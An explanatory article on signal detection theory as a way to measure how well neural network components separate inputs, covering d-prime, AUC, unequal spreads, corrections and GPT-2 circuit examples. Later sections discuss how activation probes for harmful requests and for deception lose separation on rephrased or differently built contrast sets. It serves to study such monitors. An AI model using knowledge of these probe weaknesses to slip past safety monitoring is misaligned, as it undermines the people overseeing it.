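# Signal detection theory as a causal measure of what a model component discriminates

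## Signal detection theory and the parts of a model

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how an observer decides between two possibilities when the evidence is noisy. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1940s and 1950s, first for radar and then for human sight and hearing, and memory researchers, radiologists and neuroscientists later adopted it. It is mainly used to separate how well the observer can tell the two possibilities apart from how readily the observer says "yes", since an ordinary accuracy score mixes the two. The usual measure of how well the observer tells them apart is d-prime. Another is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 at chance and 1 when the separation is perfect.

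Researchers who study the internals of neural networks have borrowed both indices. The parts of a network respond more strongly to some inputs than to others, and d-prime can measure how well those responses separate the inputs. A large d-prime does not show that the network relies on the part, which is harder to establish.

### A yes/no task

An airport baggage screener looks at X-ray images that are never perfectly clear and has to stop each bag or let it through. Bags with a weapon are the signal class, bags without one are the noise class, and stopping a bag counts as a "yes". (The arithmetic works whichever class is called the signal.) Every decision then has one of four outcomes.

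| | Screener stops the bag | Screener lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon in the bag (signal) | Hit | Miss |
| No weapon in the bag (noise) | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of signal cases that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate is the share of noise cases that get a "yes". The miss rate is 1 minus the hit rate, and the correct-rejection rate is 1 minus the false-alarm rate, so neither adds information.

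A screener who stops every bag has a hit rate of 100%, even if she never looks at the bags. Her false-alarm rate is also 100%. Measuring how well she discriminates therefore requires both rates.

Averaging the two kinds of correct decision does not fully separate a screener's skill from how readily they stop bags. Suppose screener A stops 84% of the bags with weapons and 16% of the harmless ones. With equal numbers of each, she is right 84% of the time. Screener B stops 98% of the bags with weapons but also half of the harmless ones, so he is right 74% of the time. A looks better by this measure, but according to signal detection theory the two are about equally good at reading X-rays, and B stops bags more readily.

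### The criterion and d-prime

The theory reaches that verdict by assuming that the observer reduces all the evidence in a case to a single number, the decision variable. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of a walker on a foggy night who wonders whether someone is approaching. A trace of perfume, a sound like footsteps and a vague outline combine into one quantity, the strength of the evidence that a person is there. That quantity varies from one occasion to the next even when the truth stays the same. Over many occasions, the noise cases therefore form one distribution, and the signal cases form an overlapping one with a higher average. In the standard version of the theory, both are normal distributions (bell curves) with the same standard deviation.

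The observer then picks a criterion, a value of the decision variable, and says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds it. Because the distributions overlap, no criterion avoids every error. Lowering the criterion increases both hits and false alarms. A criterion below the midpoint between the two distributions gives the observer a response bias towards "yes", and one above it gives a bias towards "no".

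None of this moves the distributions themselves. The distance between their means, in units of their common standard deviation, is d-prime:

d-prime = (mean of signal class − mean of noise class) / standard deviation

Nobody can read these means off a screener's brain, but the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are enough to recover the distance. Screener A stops 16% of the harmless bags, so 16% of the noise distribution lies above her criterion. On a normal curve, the point with 16% of the area above it is 0.99 standard deviations above the mean. She stops 84% of the bags with weapons, which puts the same criterion 0.99 standard deviations below the mean of the signal distribution. The two means must then be 0.99 + 0.99 = 1.98 standard deviations apart, or 1.99 without the rounding. In general,

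d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the area below it. For screener B the same formula gives z(0.98) − z(0.50) = 2.05 − 0 = 2.05, practically the same as for A. The difference between them is in the criterion: hers is at the midpoint and his is about one standard deviation lower.

Textbooks differ on where they measure the criterion from. Landy gives the example of an observer with 47 hits in 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 noise trials. The hit rate is 0.783 and the false-alarm rate is 0.35, so d-prime is 0.784 + 0.385 = 1.169. Landy measures the criterion from the mean of the noise distribution, which gives 0.385. Others measure it from the midpoint between the noise and signal means, where zero means no bias. This gives about −0.2, a slight bias towards "yes". Both conventions give the same d-prime.

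The formula fails when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. The common fix is to add half a trial to each outcome in the affected row of the table. Landy reports that always adding half a trial to all four cells is less biased. This correction lowers the 1.169 to 1.147.

Where should a sensible observer put the criterion? That depends on how common signals are and on what each error costs. If both errors cost the same, the best place for it, counted from the noise mean, is

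criterion = d-prime/2 + ln(share of noise cases / share of signal cases) / d-prime

For a screener with a d-prime of 2 and a weapon in one bag out of 100, this comes to 3.3 standard deviations, far above even the average bag with a weapon. Her hit rate falls to about 10%, and her ability to tell the bags apart has not changed at all. (In a real airport a missed bomb costs vastly more than a needless search, which pulls the criterion back down. Landy notes that people place it badly when signals are this rare.)

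Ashby and Wenger (2023) write in *Statistical Decision Theory* that thousands of applications have confirmed the split between discrimination and bias, with signal strength mostly affecting d-prime, rewards and penalties mostly affecting the criterion, and either one likely to affect accuracy. But they point out that a single pair of rates can't test the theory. The model uses two rates to calculate two values, d-prime and the criterion, so it fits any pair perfectly, even if the underlying distributions are not normal or have unequal spreads. There is a modified index, d-sub-a, for unequal spreads.

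### Where the theory came from

The vocabulary of hits, misses and false alarms seems to go back to the Second World War, when, as Ashby and Wenger recount, someone had to decide whether a blip was an enemy submarine that warranted a depth charge. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) imagined an observer who receives a varying voltage over a fixed interval and must decide whether its source is noise alone or a signal plus noise. They derived the best possible receiver for several such cases. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Peterson and Birdsall worked on ideal detectors at the Electronic Defense Group of the University of Michigan, and their colleague Wilson Tanner applied the ideas to psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. In *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, Tanner and Swets (1954) used them to study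 people looking for a flash of light against a uniformly lit background. This broke with the older view that the senses have a fixed threshold below which a stimulus goes undetected, because observers can move their criterion. David Green and John Swets set out the whole approach in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. Mechanistic Validity, an online project that proposes standards of evidence for claims about the inner workings of neural networks, cites this book for d-prime and AUC in its *measurement theory*.

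### Components, circuits and interventions

A neural network is a series of calculations, and researchers can read or overwrite the result of any step. A component is a part of the network that they can measure and alter in this way. It may be a single neuron, the output of a whole layer, a learned feature (a pattern of activity that an algorithm has found) or an attention head (a unit that carries information from earlier words to later ones).

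GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Suppose it has to continue this sentence:

*After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to*

The sensible next word is "Anna", the name that occurs only once. Researchers call this task indirect object identification, and it is a standard test case because the model does it well and it is simple enough to trace. A circuit is a set of components and their connections that researchers claim carries out one task. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M4* counts 26 of the 144 heads in the circuit for this task. They include the name-mover heads, which attend from the end of the sentence back to a name and copy it into the prediction.

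A circuit is a causal claim, so testing it means interfering with the model and looking at the output. There are two common interventions.

Ablation replaces a component's output with an uninformative value: zero, its average output over many inputs, or its output on another random input. If ablating a name-mover head shrinks the model's preference for "Anna" over "Tom", the head was contributing to that preference.

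Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output from another run that the researcher has chosen. A good choice here is the same sentence with Anna handing over the keys, which makes "Tom" the right answer. The researcher runs the model on that sentence, saves the head's output, then runs the original sentence again with the saved output pasted in and nothing else changed. If the prediction moves from "Anna" towards "Tom", the head's output carried information about which name to give, and later parts of the model used it. Researchers also use patching earlier in an investigation to find candidate components, and Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens* lists it among the methods for proposing circuits.

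### Three questions with one name

D-prime is defined as a distance between two means, so it doesn't require anyone to give a "yes" response. It can be computed for any set of numbers that someone has sorted into two classes. This makes it widely applicable, but it also means that people who report "a d-prime of 2" for some part of a model may be measuring quite different things. People use d-prime to answer at least three different questions.

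| Question | Signal class | Noise class | Decision variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a component's activity separate two classes of input? | Sentences where "Anna" is right | Sentences where "Tom" is right | A number read from the head |
| Does the model's output separate them less without the component? | Sentences where "Anna" is right | Sentences where "Tom" is right | The model's score for "Anna" minus its score for "Tom" |
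| Does a search method separate circuit members from non-members? | Heads in the circuit | Heads outside it | The method's score for each head |

To test whether a head's activity separates the sentences, a researcher might record the attention weight the head puts on "Anna" at the last word and subtract the weight it puts on "Tom". If this difference averages 0.3 over the "Anna" sentences and −0.3 over the "Tom" sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each class, then d-prime is 2. If the two distributions are also normal, a researcher who saw only this difference and put the criterion halfway between the means would classify about 84% of the sentences correctly. A d-prime or AUC computed this way is called activation separation.

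Physiologists were computing activation separation more than half a century ago. Tanner (1961), in *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data*, describes how R. Fitzhugh counted nerve impulses from the dark-adapted eye of a cat after flashes of different intensities, built a distribution of counts for each intensity and for no flash, and expressed the distance between them as d-prime. In the cat's eye, d-prime grew roughly in proportion to the intensity of the flash. In Tanner's own experiments, where people reported what they saw, it grew with the square of the intensity or faster. He guessed that the people were uncertain about when and where the flash would come, and that this uncertainty might enter in the brain rather than the eye. The comparison is loose because it crosses species, but it is an early case of d-prime growing at different rates in a component and in behaviour.

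Testing whether the model's output depends on the head requires an intervention. The sentences and classes stay the same, but the decision variable is now the model's score for "Anna" as the next word minus its score for "Tom". The researcher computes d-prime on that difference twice, once with the model intact and once with the head ablated. If output separation falls from 3.0 to 2.2, the separation loss is 0.8. Ablation can also shift this difference by the same amount for both classes, which changes some of the model's answers without changing d-prime. A head with an activation separation of 2 may well have a separation loss of zero, perhaps because no later part of the model uses the head's output or because other heads supply the same information.

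When the thing under test is a search method, the cases are the heads rather than sentences. The signal class is the 26 heads that belong to the circuit, the noise class is the other 118, and the decision variable is the score the method gives each head. A hit is a circuit head that the method flags, and a false alarm is an outside head that it flags. Like the careless baggage screener, a method that flags all 144 heads has a perfect hit rate. *Criterion M4* covers this kind of test, and *Mechanistic Validity* counts a d-prime of 2.0 or more as good discrimination. A method that flagged 22 of the 26 circuit heads and 19 of the 118 others would just pass, with z(0.846) − z(0.161) = 2.01. Someone must already have settled which heads belong to the circuit before this can be calculated. The 2.01 measures the search method's performance, not how well any particular head separates "Anna" sentences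 from "Tom" sentences or what the model would lose without that head.

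## How d-prime and the area under the ROC curve are related

Given one score per sentence from a component, a researcher can summarise how well the scores separate two classes with either d-prime or the AUC. If the scores in both classes are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, either index determines the other, and a d-prime of 2 corresponds to an AUC of 0.92. A component's scores may not be distributed this way, and the conversion can then be quite inaccurate.

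### Drawing the curve

The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion moves. (The initials stand for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from radar.) Suppose the signal class is five sentences where "Anna" is the right next word and the noise class is five where "Tom" is right. The component's scores are:

- "Anna" sentences: 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, −0.1
- "Tom" sentences: 0.2, 0.0, −0.3, −0.4, −0.6

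With the criterion above 0.7, no sentence gets a "yes" and both rates are 0. The researcher then lowers the criterion past one score at a time.

| Criterion just below | Sentence it passes | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anna | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Anna | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.4 | Anna | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.2 | one of each | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.0 | Tom | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| −0.1 | Anna | 1.0 | 0.4 |
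| −0.3 | Tom | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| −0.4 | Tom | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| −0.6 | Tom | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Each "Anna" sentence moves the curve up by a fifth, and each "Tom" sentence moves it right by a fifth. The tie at 0.2 moves it diagonally, up and to the right. If a component separated the two classes perfectly, its curve would go straight up the left edge and then along the top. If its scores were unrelated to the class, the curve would, on average, follow the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right.

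Psychologists can't read the scores in a person's head, so they usually build such a curve from confidence ratings collected on each trial. Landy describes a five-step scale that runs upwards from "I'm sure a face is not present". The experimenter first counts only the top rating as a "yes", then the top two, and so on, which yields four points. In general, a scale with r steps yields r − 1 points, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, and the experimenter has to fill in the rest of the curve. A component's scores are all on record, so the experimenter can draw its curve without filling anything in.

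### The area is the chance of ranking a pair correctly

The area under the example curve is easiest to add up in columns. Each "Tom" sentence contributes a column one fifth wide, and the column's height is the share of "Anna" sentences that score higher than that "Tom" sentence, with a tie counting as half. For the "Tom" sentence at 0.2, three "Anna" sentences score higher and one ties, so the height is 3.5/5 = 0.7. The height is 0.8 for the "Tom" sentence at 0.0 and 1 for each of the other three. The AUC is the average of the five heights, 0.90.

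That sum is a count of pairs. There are 25 ways to pair an "Anna" sentence with a "Tom" sentence. The "Anna" sentence scores higher in 22 pairs, lower in two, and the same in one. Counting the tie as half gives 22.5 out of 25, or 0.90 again. The 22.5 is the Mann-Whitney U statistic, which statisticians use to test whether one group tends to score higher than another. The AUC is U divided by the number of pairs.

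Landy proves the same thing for smooth curves by cutting the area under the curve into horizontal strips. Each strip corresponds to one possible score for a signal case. Its thickness is the chance that a signal case gets that score, and its length is the chance that a noise case scores lower. The strips add up to the whole area, which is therefore the chance that a random signal case scores above a random noise case.

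The area under the ROC curve (AUC) equals the proportion of correct answers an ideal observer would give in a forced-choice task, where each trial presents one signal and one noise case and the observer must say which is which. Swets (1986), in *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy*, notes that this equality holds for distributions of any shape. An AUC of 0.90 therefore means that the observer would be correct on 90% of trials, even if the distributions are not normal.

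The AUC doesn't depend on how common the signal class is, because each rate is calculated from examples of only one class. Swapping the labels of the two classes changes the AUC to 1 minus its old value and reverses the sign of d-prime. A component with an AUC of 0.1 therefore separates the classes as well as one with an AUC of 0.9, but in the opposite direction.

### Converting one index into the other

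To get from d-prime to AUC, draw one score at random from each class and subtract the noise score from the signal score. The mean of this difference is the distance between the class means. Its variance is the sum of the two class variances, so if both classes have the standard deviation σ, the difference has the standard deviation √2 × σ. The pair is in the right order whenever the difference is above zero. If both classes are normal, the difference is normal too, and the chance of that is

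AUC = Φ(distance between means / (√2 × σ)) = Φ(d-prime / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. Φ undoes z, so the formula also runs backwards: d-prime = √2 × z(AUC).

Landy derives the √2 geometrically. Each forced-choice trial is a point whose coordinates are its first and second scores, measured in standard deviations from the noise mean. Trials with the signal first centre on (d-prime, 0), and trials with the signal second centre on (0, d-prime). These centres are √2 times d-prime apart, so a pair of cases gives √2 times the separation of a single case.

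This is why the AUC is higher than the accuracy on single cases. The table compares the two for equal numbers of signal and noise cases, with the criterion halfway between the means.

| d-prime | AUC | Single cases classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 77% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 84% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 93% |

Someone who classified sentences one at a time using scores from a component with an AUC of 0.92 would be wrong on about one in six, so reading that AUC as 92% accuracy overrates the component.

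### When the two classes have different spreads

Suppose the noise class has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the signal class has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. Dividing the distance between the means by the noise standard deviation gives a d-prime of 2, but dividing it by the signal standard deviation gives 1.

The d-prime computed from a hit rate and a false-alarm rate can change with the observer's criterion, even when the distributions stay the same. With the criterion at 0, the hit rate is 0.84 and the false-alarm rate is 0.50, which makes d-prime 1.0. With a more cautious criterion of 2, the rates are 0.50 and 0.02, and d-prime is 2.0.

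The usual remedy is d-sub-a, which divides by the root mean square of the two standard deviations:

d-sub-a = (mean of signal class − mean of noise class) / √((signal variance + noise variance) / 2)

Here it is 2 / √2.5 = 1.26. The derivation of the AUC goes through as before, with the two variances added separately, and gives

AUC = Φ(d-sub-a / √2)

which is 0.81 in this case. When the spreads are equal, d-sub-a is the same as d-prime.

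An experimenter who can't see the scores can still recover d-sub-a from the ROC curve. The trick is to plot z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate). Moving the criterion up by one noise standard deviation moves it by only half a signal standard deviation in the example, so the points fall on a straight line with a slope of 0.5. In general the slope s is the noise standard deviation divided by the signal standard deviation. Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein, in *Stop using d′ and start using da*, then compute

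d-sub-a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate))

Both criteria in the example now lead to 1.26.

Unequal spreads are common in human judgments. Swets collected ROC curves from perception, memory, weather forecasting, lie detection and medical diagnosis. Straight lines fitted them well on z axes, but the slopes were mostly between 0.7 and 1.0, with a few as low as 0.5 or as high as 1.5. He also calculated that d-prime on one such curve with a shallow slope falls from about 2.7 at the left end to about 1.3 at the right end.

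Levi and colleagues tested how large this problem is in practice. Their 960 participants each studied two lists of words and then rated how sure they were that they had seen each test word before. Half of the words in both tests were old, but the instructions implied that about 30% were old in one test and about 70% in the other. This moved the criterion, as intended, but should not have changed people's memory. They called 41% of the words old when the instructions implied about 30%, and 60% when the instructions implied about 70%.

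The researchers then divided the participants at random into thousands of imaginary experiments and counted how often a standard test showed a difference in memory that was significant at the 5% level. With d-prime, the difference was significant in 13% of experiments with 24 people and 79% of those with 192. With d-sub-a, the figures were 5% and 15%.

The 15% is still three times too high. Levi and colleagues attribute this to the slope, which they had to estimate for each person from five points or fewer. Their evidence for equal memory was that two average ROC curves overlapped on a plot, so another possibility is that the instructions changed memory slightly. Either way, d-prime did far worse on the same data. Someone studying a component has an easier job because they can compute both standard deviations directly from the scores.

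### What moves one index and leaves the other alone

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so any transformation that keeps the order, such as taking logarithms of positive scores, leaves it unchanged. D-prime and d-sub-a also stay the same under a change of units, because the distance between the means scales by the same factor as the standard deviations. But a transformation that stretches some parts of the scale more than others will change them.

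Suppose the logarithm of a component's activity is normally distributed in both classes, with a standard deviation of 1 in each and a d-prime of 2. If the researcher computes d-sub-a on the raw activity instead, the value falls to about 0.9, because the largest values inflate the spread of the signal class. The AUC is 0.92 on both scales. So a d-prime for a model's output can depend on whether the researcher uses probabilities or their logarithms.

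Swets points out that the area under a straight line fitted on z axes requires only that some order-preserving transformation would make both classes normal. The scores themselves need not be normal. In this example, d-sub-a is therefore 2 on both scales when read off the ROC curve, and only the value computed from raw means and standard deviations drops to 0.9. Two people can both report a correct d-sub-a for the same component and still differ by a factor of about two.

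Outliers cause a similar problem. In the ten-sentence example, d-sub-a is 1.79, which converts to an AUC of 0.90, the same value that counting pairs gives. If the highest "Anna" score were 7 instead of 0.7, the signal mean would be further from the noise mean, but d-sub-a would fall to 0.85 because the spread would increase by a larger factor. The AUC from counting pairs would stay at 0.90, since that score was already above every "Tom" score.

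The drawback of this stability is that the AUC changes little near the top of its range. Raising d-prime from 3 to 4 raises the AUC only from 0.983 to 0.998, and once every signal case scores above every noise case, the AUC is 1 no matter how large the gap between the classes is. D-prime keeps growing with the gap, so it can still distinguish two components that both separate the classes almost perfectly. However, as Stanislaw and Todorov remark, a particular value of d-prime is often hard to interpret, whereas an AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen signal case scores above a randomly chosen noise case.

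### D-prime from a single pair of rates

When a researcher has only a model's yes/no answers, with no underlying scores, d-prime has to be computed from a single hit rate and false-alarm rate. If either rate is 0 or 1, d-prime has no finite value without a correction. This can easily happen on a small contrast set, where a model may make no mistakes.

The log-linear rule is a correction that always adds half a trial to each of the four outcomes. The main alternative, the 1/(2N) rule, replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials used to calculate the rate, and leaves all other rates unchanged. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values* (Hautus, 1995) compared the two rules on simulated observers with a known d-prime, using 10,000 experiments for each combination of d-prime, criterion and number of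 trials.

The log-linear rule was usually closer to the true d-prime, and its average estimate was always too low. The 1/(2N) rule's average estimate could be too low or too high. It did worst with observers who said "yes" to nearly everything. For a true d-prime of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.95, its average estimate was only 0.56 with 100 trials and 0.95 with 400. For a true d-prime of 3 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, its average estimate with 100 trials was slightly too high, at 3.12, while the log-linear rule gave 2.98.

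If a model makes no errors on a test, no correction can recover its true d-prime. Under the log-linear rule, its estimated d-prime is 3.96 if the test had 20 signal and 20 noise cases, 5.16 if it had 100 of each, and 6.58 if it had 1,000 of each. These values differ only because the tests differ in length. Brown and White, in *The optimal correction for estimating extreme discriminability*, call such corrections arbitrary. A d-prime of 5 from an error-free test therefore reflects the choice of correction and the number of cases, and should be interpreted with caution.

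Hautus recommends avoiding the problem where possible by collecting ratings, because the resulting points are rarely all extreme. For a component, the equivalent is to use its scores directly. D-prime calculated from the means and standard deviations of the scores is finite unless the scores don't vary at all within either class.

### Why no index is free of a model

Swets argues that people who use a simpler index than d-prime still make assumptions, but leave them unstated. For any index computed from one pair of rates, he finds the other pairs that give the same value. Those pairs form a curve, and anyone who uses the index assumes that an observer of constant skill moves along that curve as the criterion changes. If real observers move along a different curve, the index will change even though their skill has not.

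Percent correct fails this test badly, partly because it depends on how common signals are. At 70% correct with a false-alarm rate of 0.40, the hit rate must be 1.0 if a quarter of the cases are signals, 0.80 if half are, and 0.73 if three quarters are. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate removes this dependence, but the curves for that index are parallel straight lines. An observer who moved along one of these lines would have only three internal states: certain of a signal, certain of noise, and completely uncertain. Swets found no data that resembled this pattern.

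One psychologist had recommended Yule's Q, a measure of association from statistics, over d-prime because it seemed to assume less. Swets drew the ROC curves that Q implies and found that they nearly match those of d-prime over most of the range. They are exactly the curves of two logistic distributions (which look much like normal ones) with equal spreads. He gave Q and d-prime a grade of C, the indices with straight or nearly straight curves a D, and the area under a fitted ROC curve a B.

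Even the area depends on an assumption when it is calculated from a single point. Landy's observer, with a hit rate of 0.783 and a false-alarm rate of 0.35, had a d-prime of 1.169, which converts to an AUC of 0.80. To avoid assuming bell curves, one could instead join the same point to the two corners with straight lines, which gives an area of 0.72. But this method assumes the three-state observer instead, since the area depends only on the difference between the two rates.

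Swets's argument is weaker against an AUC computed directly from all the scores, because that calculation is correct for distributions of any shape. But treating this AUC as a measure of separation still assumes that a higher score is always better evidence for the signal class.

### Two components that the indices misjudge

A component might score 0 when a sentence contains no pronoun, +3 when it contains "he" and −3 when it contains "she". Suppose the signal class is sentences with a pronoun, half with "he" and half with "she". Both classes then have a mean of 0, so d-sub-a is 0. Half of the signal cases score above every noise case and half score below, so the AUC is 0.5. Both indices are at chance, but a rule with two cut-points that answers "yes" above 1.5 or below −1.5 classifies every sentence correctly.

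The problem is the single criterion. Landy shows that the best possible observer uses the likelihood ratio to decide when to say "yes". This ratio is the probability of the score in a signal case divided by its probability in a noise case. With normal classes of equal spread, the ratio rises steadily with the score, so one criterion is enough. With unequal spreads it is high at both ends, and the best rule needs two cut-points. A milder version of the pronoun component has normal classes with equal means and a signal spread three times the noise spread. The AUC is again 0.5, but a rule with two cut-points classifies 74% of the cases correctly.

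Once someone suspects this pattern the repair is easy. Using the distance from 0 as the decision variable gives the pronoun component an AUC of 1. The hard part is noticing. Comparing the AUC with the value that d-sub-a predicts won't help, since a d-sub-a of 0 converts to exactly 0.5 and the two agree perfectly. A histogram of the scores would show it at once. (If the evidence is spread over several numbers rather than one, there are more ways to miss it.)

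The comparison does reveal a mismatch for sparse features, which are 0 on most inputs. Suppose a learned feature equals 1 on 30% of the signal inputs and 0 on all other inputs. The signal input scores higher in 30% of signal-noise pairs, and the other 70% are ties that count half, so the AUC is 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65. The signal class has a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.21, and the noise class has a mean and a variance of 0. This makes d-sub-a 0.3 / √0.105 = 0.93, which converts to an AUC of 0.74. The converted value is 0.09 too high because a feature with two values is far from normally distributed.

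Calculating d-prime from the rates is even worse, because the hit rate is 0.30 and the false-alarm rate is 0, which makes d-prime infinite. With the log-linear rule, d-prime is 2.06 for 100 inputs per class, enough to clear a pass mark of 2.0, and 2.77 for 1,000 per class. The same feature can therefore have a d-prime of 0.93, 2.06, 2.77 or infinity, depending on the method and the size of the test.

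The sparse feature's ROC curve rises vertically to a hit rate of 0.30, then runs straight to the top right corner. This shape is predicted by an older theory of perception, in which a signal either crosses a fixed threshold or leaves the observer guessing. Swets rejected the theory because human data did not fit it. However, his evidence came from people and diagnostic tools, and a sparse feature does produce this curve.

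The AUC of 0.65 is correct as a count of pairs, but it doesn't show the feature's most useful property, which is that the input is always a signal when the feature is active. A component with the same AUC whose values are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes has a d-prime of 0.54. If its criterion is high enough to limit false alarms to one in a thousand, it detects about 0.5% of the signal inputs, whereas the sparse feature detects 30% with no false alarms.

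## Measuring how well a component's activity separates two classes

Measuring activation separation requires no interference with the model. For an attention head in GPT-2 Small there are four steps:

1. Choose a contrast set, such as 100 sentences where "Anna" is the right next word and 100 where "Tom" is.
2. Run the model on every sentence and record the head's output at the last word, which is a list of 64 numbers.
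3. Reduce the 64 numbers to one, the decision variable.
4. Compute the index on sentences that had no part in choosing the reduction.

If the class belongs to a whole text rather than to one position, the researcher also has to combine the component's scores across tokens (the words and word pieces that a model reads). Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, studied detectors of harmful requests and averaged the model's activity over the last eight tokens of each prompt. Taking the highest score is also common, but it tends to give longer texts higher scores. Suppose a component's score on each token is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, whatever the class. The highest of 10 such scores averages 1.54, and the highest of 100 averages 2.51. If the signal texts have 100 tokens and the noise texts have 10, d-sub-a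 is about 1.9, even though the component carries no information about the class. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in language models, describes taking the highest score in one place and the average in another, which makes the measurement harder to repeat.

Step 4 applies to every choice the researcher makes using the labels, including which layer to read. Tsatsos set aside whole groups of related prompts for testing and chose the layer using only the other groups. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) acknowledges that it used test AUC to choose some of its settings, which leaks a little test data into the result. Picking the best of many heads inflates the index in the same way.

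### Which number to use

A single neuron's activation is already one number, so the researcher doesn't need to reduce it and only has to check which class has the higher activations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists some neurons with an AUC of 1.000 and others with an AUC of 0.000, and both values mean perfect separation, in opposite directions. But a network can spread information over many neurons, so that no single one separates the classes well.

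A researcher can reduce a head's 64 numbers to one score by projecting them onto the difference of the class means. The researcher averages the head's output over the "Anna" sentences and over the "Tom" sentences, then subtracts one list of averages from the other to get 64 weights. The score for a sentence is the sum of the head's 64 outputs, each multiplied by its weight. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computes d-prime on projections like this, with the two class variances averaged, which makes it d-sub-a. Its formula uses the training pairs, so it overstates the separation for any direction fitted to those pairs.

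A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each of the component's outputs by a trained weight and adds up the results. Training can give less weight to outputs that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the class. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares a linear probe with the difference of means and a small neural network at the same layer. The difference of means has no trained weights, so comparing it with the probe shows whether training helped. The neural network would do much better than the probe if a linear rule missed part of the signal.

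Training a linear probe doesn't always separate two classes better than using the difference of their means. Wu and colleagues tested detectors for 500 concepts on two of Google's Gemma models, with 144 training examples per concept. The difference of means had an average AUC of 0.942 and the linear probe had 0.940, which is not a significant difference. The direction in which the positive examples varied most had an average of only 0.652, so a direction with a lot of variation may have little to do with the class.

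The fourth option is the head's direct contribution to the output. GPT-2 Small adds up the outputs of all its components, rescales the sum, and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get a raw score, called a logit, for every word in its vocabulary. If we treat the rescaling as fixed, we can calculate how much one head adds to the logit for "Anna" minus the logit for "Tom". This calculation has no parameters to fit, so it can't overfit. But it leaves out the head's effects through later components. A head that passes the name to another head may add nothing directly to either logit, even though its output separates the sentences perfectly.

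### The spread comes from the inputs

An animal's neurons respond differently each time it sees the same image, and physiologists use d-prime to compare the difference in response to two images with this trial-to-trial noise. A network given the same sentence twice produces the same activations both times. Randomness enters only if the model samples words and then takes its own text as input. With one "Anna" sentence and one "Tom" sentence, a head's activity would have no spread within either class, and any difference between the two, however small, would make d-prime infinite.

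The standard deviation in a component's d-prime measures how much the component's activity varies across inputs of the same class. The researcher chooses those inputs, so d-prime depends on the contrast set as well as the component.

Suppose a component's score averages 2.0 on harmful requests, 0 on everyday requests and 1.2 on harmless requests that sound harmful, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. With everyday requests as the noise class, d-prime is 2.0 and the AUC is 0.92. If the noise class is instead the harmless requests that sound harmful, d-prime drops to 0.8 and the AUC to 0.71. A researcher could also raise d-prime by writing all the requests from one template. If that halved the standard deviations without changing the means, the d-prime of 2.0 would become 4.0.

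Real probes show the same effect. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to tell malicious requests from ordinary ones and had GPT-4o rewrite the malicious requests into harmless ones of the same form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". For one Gemma model, accuracy on one set of requests fell from 98.6% to 24.5% after the rewrite. That looks like total failure, but every rewritten request is harmless, so 24.5% correct is a false-alarm rate of 75.5%. If 98.6% is the hit rate on the original requests, then

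d-prime = z(0.986) − z(0.755) = 2.20 − 0.69 = 1.51

A probe that is right on 98.6% of both malicious and ordinary requests has a d-prime of 4.4. This estimate, from a single pair of rates, suggests that the probe still distinguishes requests about bombs from requests about bread, but much less well, and that its criterion is far too low for the new noise class.

Tsatsos reports AUCs, which don't depend on a criterion. He trained probes on XSTest, a set of prompts whose safe half deliberately includes alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?". The AUC was between 0.878 and 0.931 on held-out XSTest prompts. It fell to between 0.669 and 0.840 on prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark where all the safe prompts sound harmful. Part of this drop may come from the change of source rather than from harder safe prompts, because the probes were not trained on OR-Bench.

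The contrast set also affects which direction the researcher finds. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes, trained with different pairs of instructions to be honest or deceptive, different facts, different tokens and different layers. The pair of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUC on the evaluation data, and the layer for 2.7%. (The comparison covered only three layers.)

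A large value also gives little information about differences within a class. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) uses Hedges' g, a statistic closely related to d-prime, to compare designed types of prompt with random text. One of its measures separates few-shot prompts, which contain worked examples, from random text by 6.84 standard deviations in GPT-2. But the paper reports that within a prompt type, its measures carry almost no information about the target outcome.

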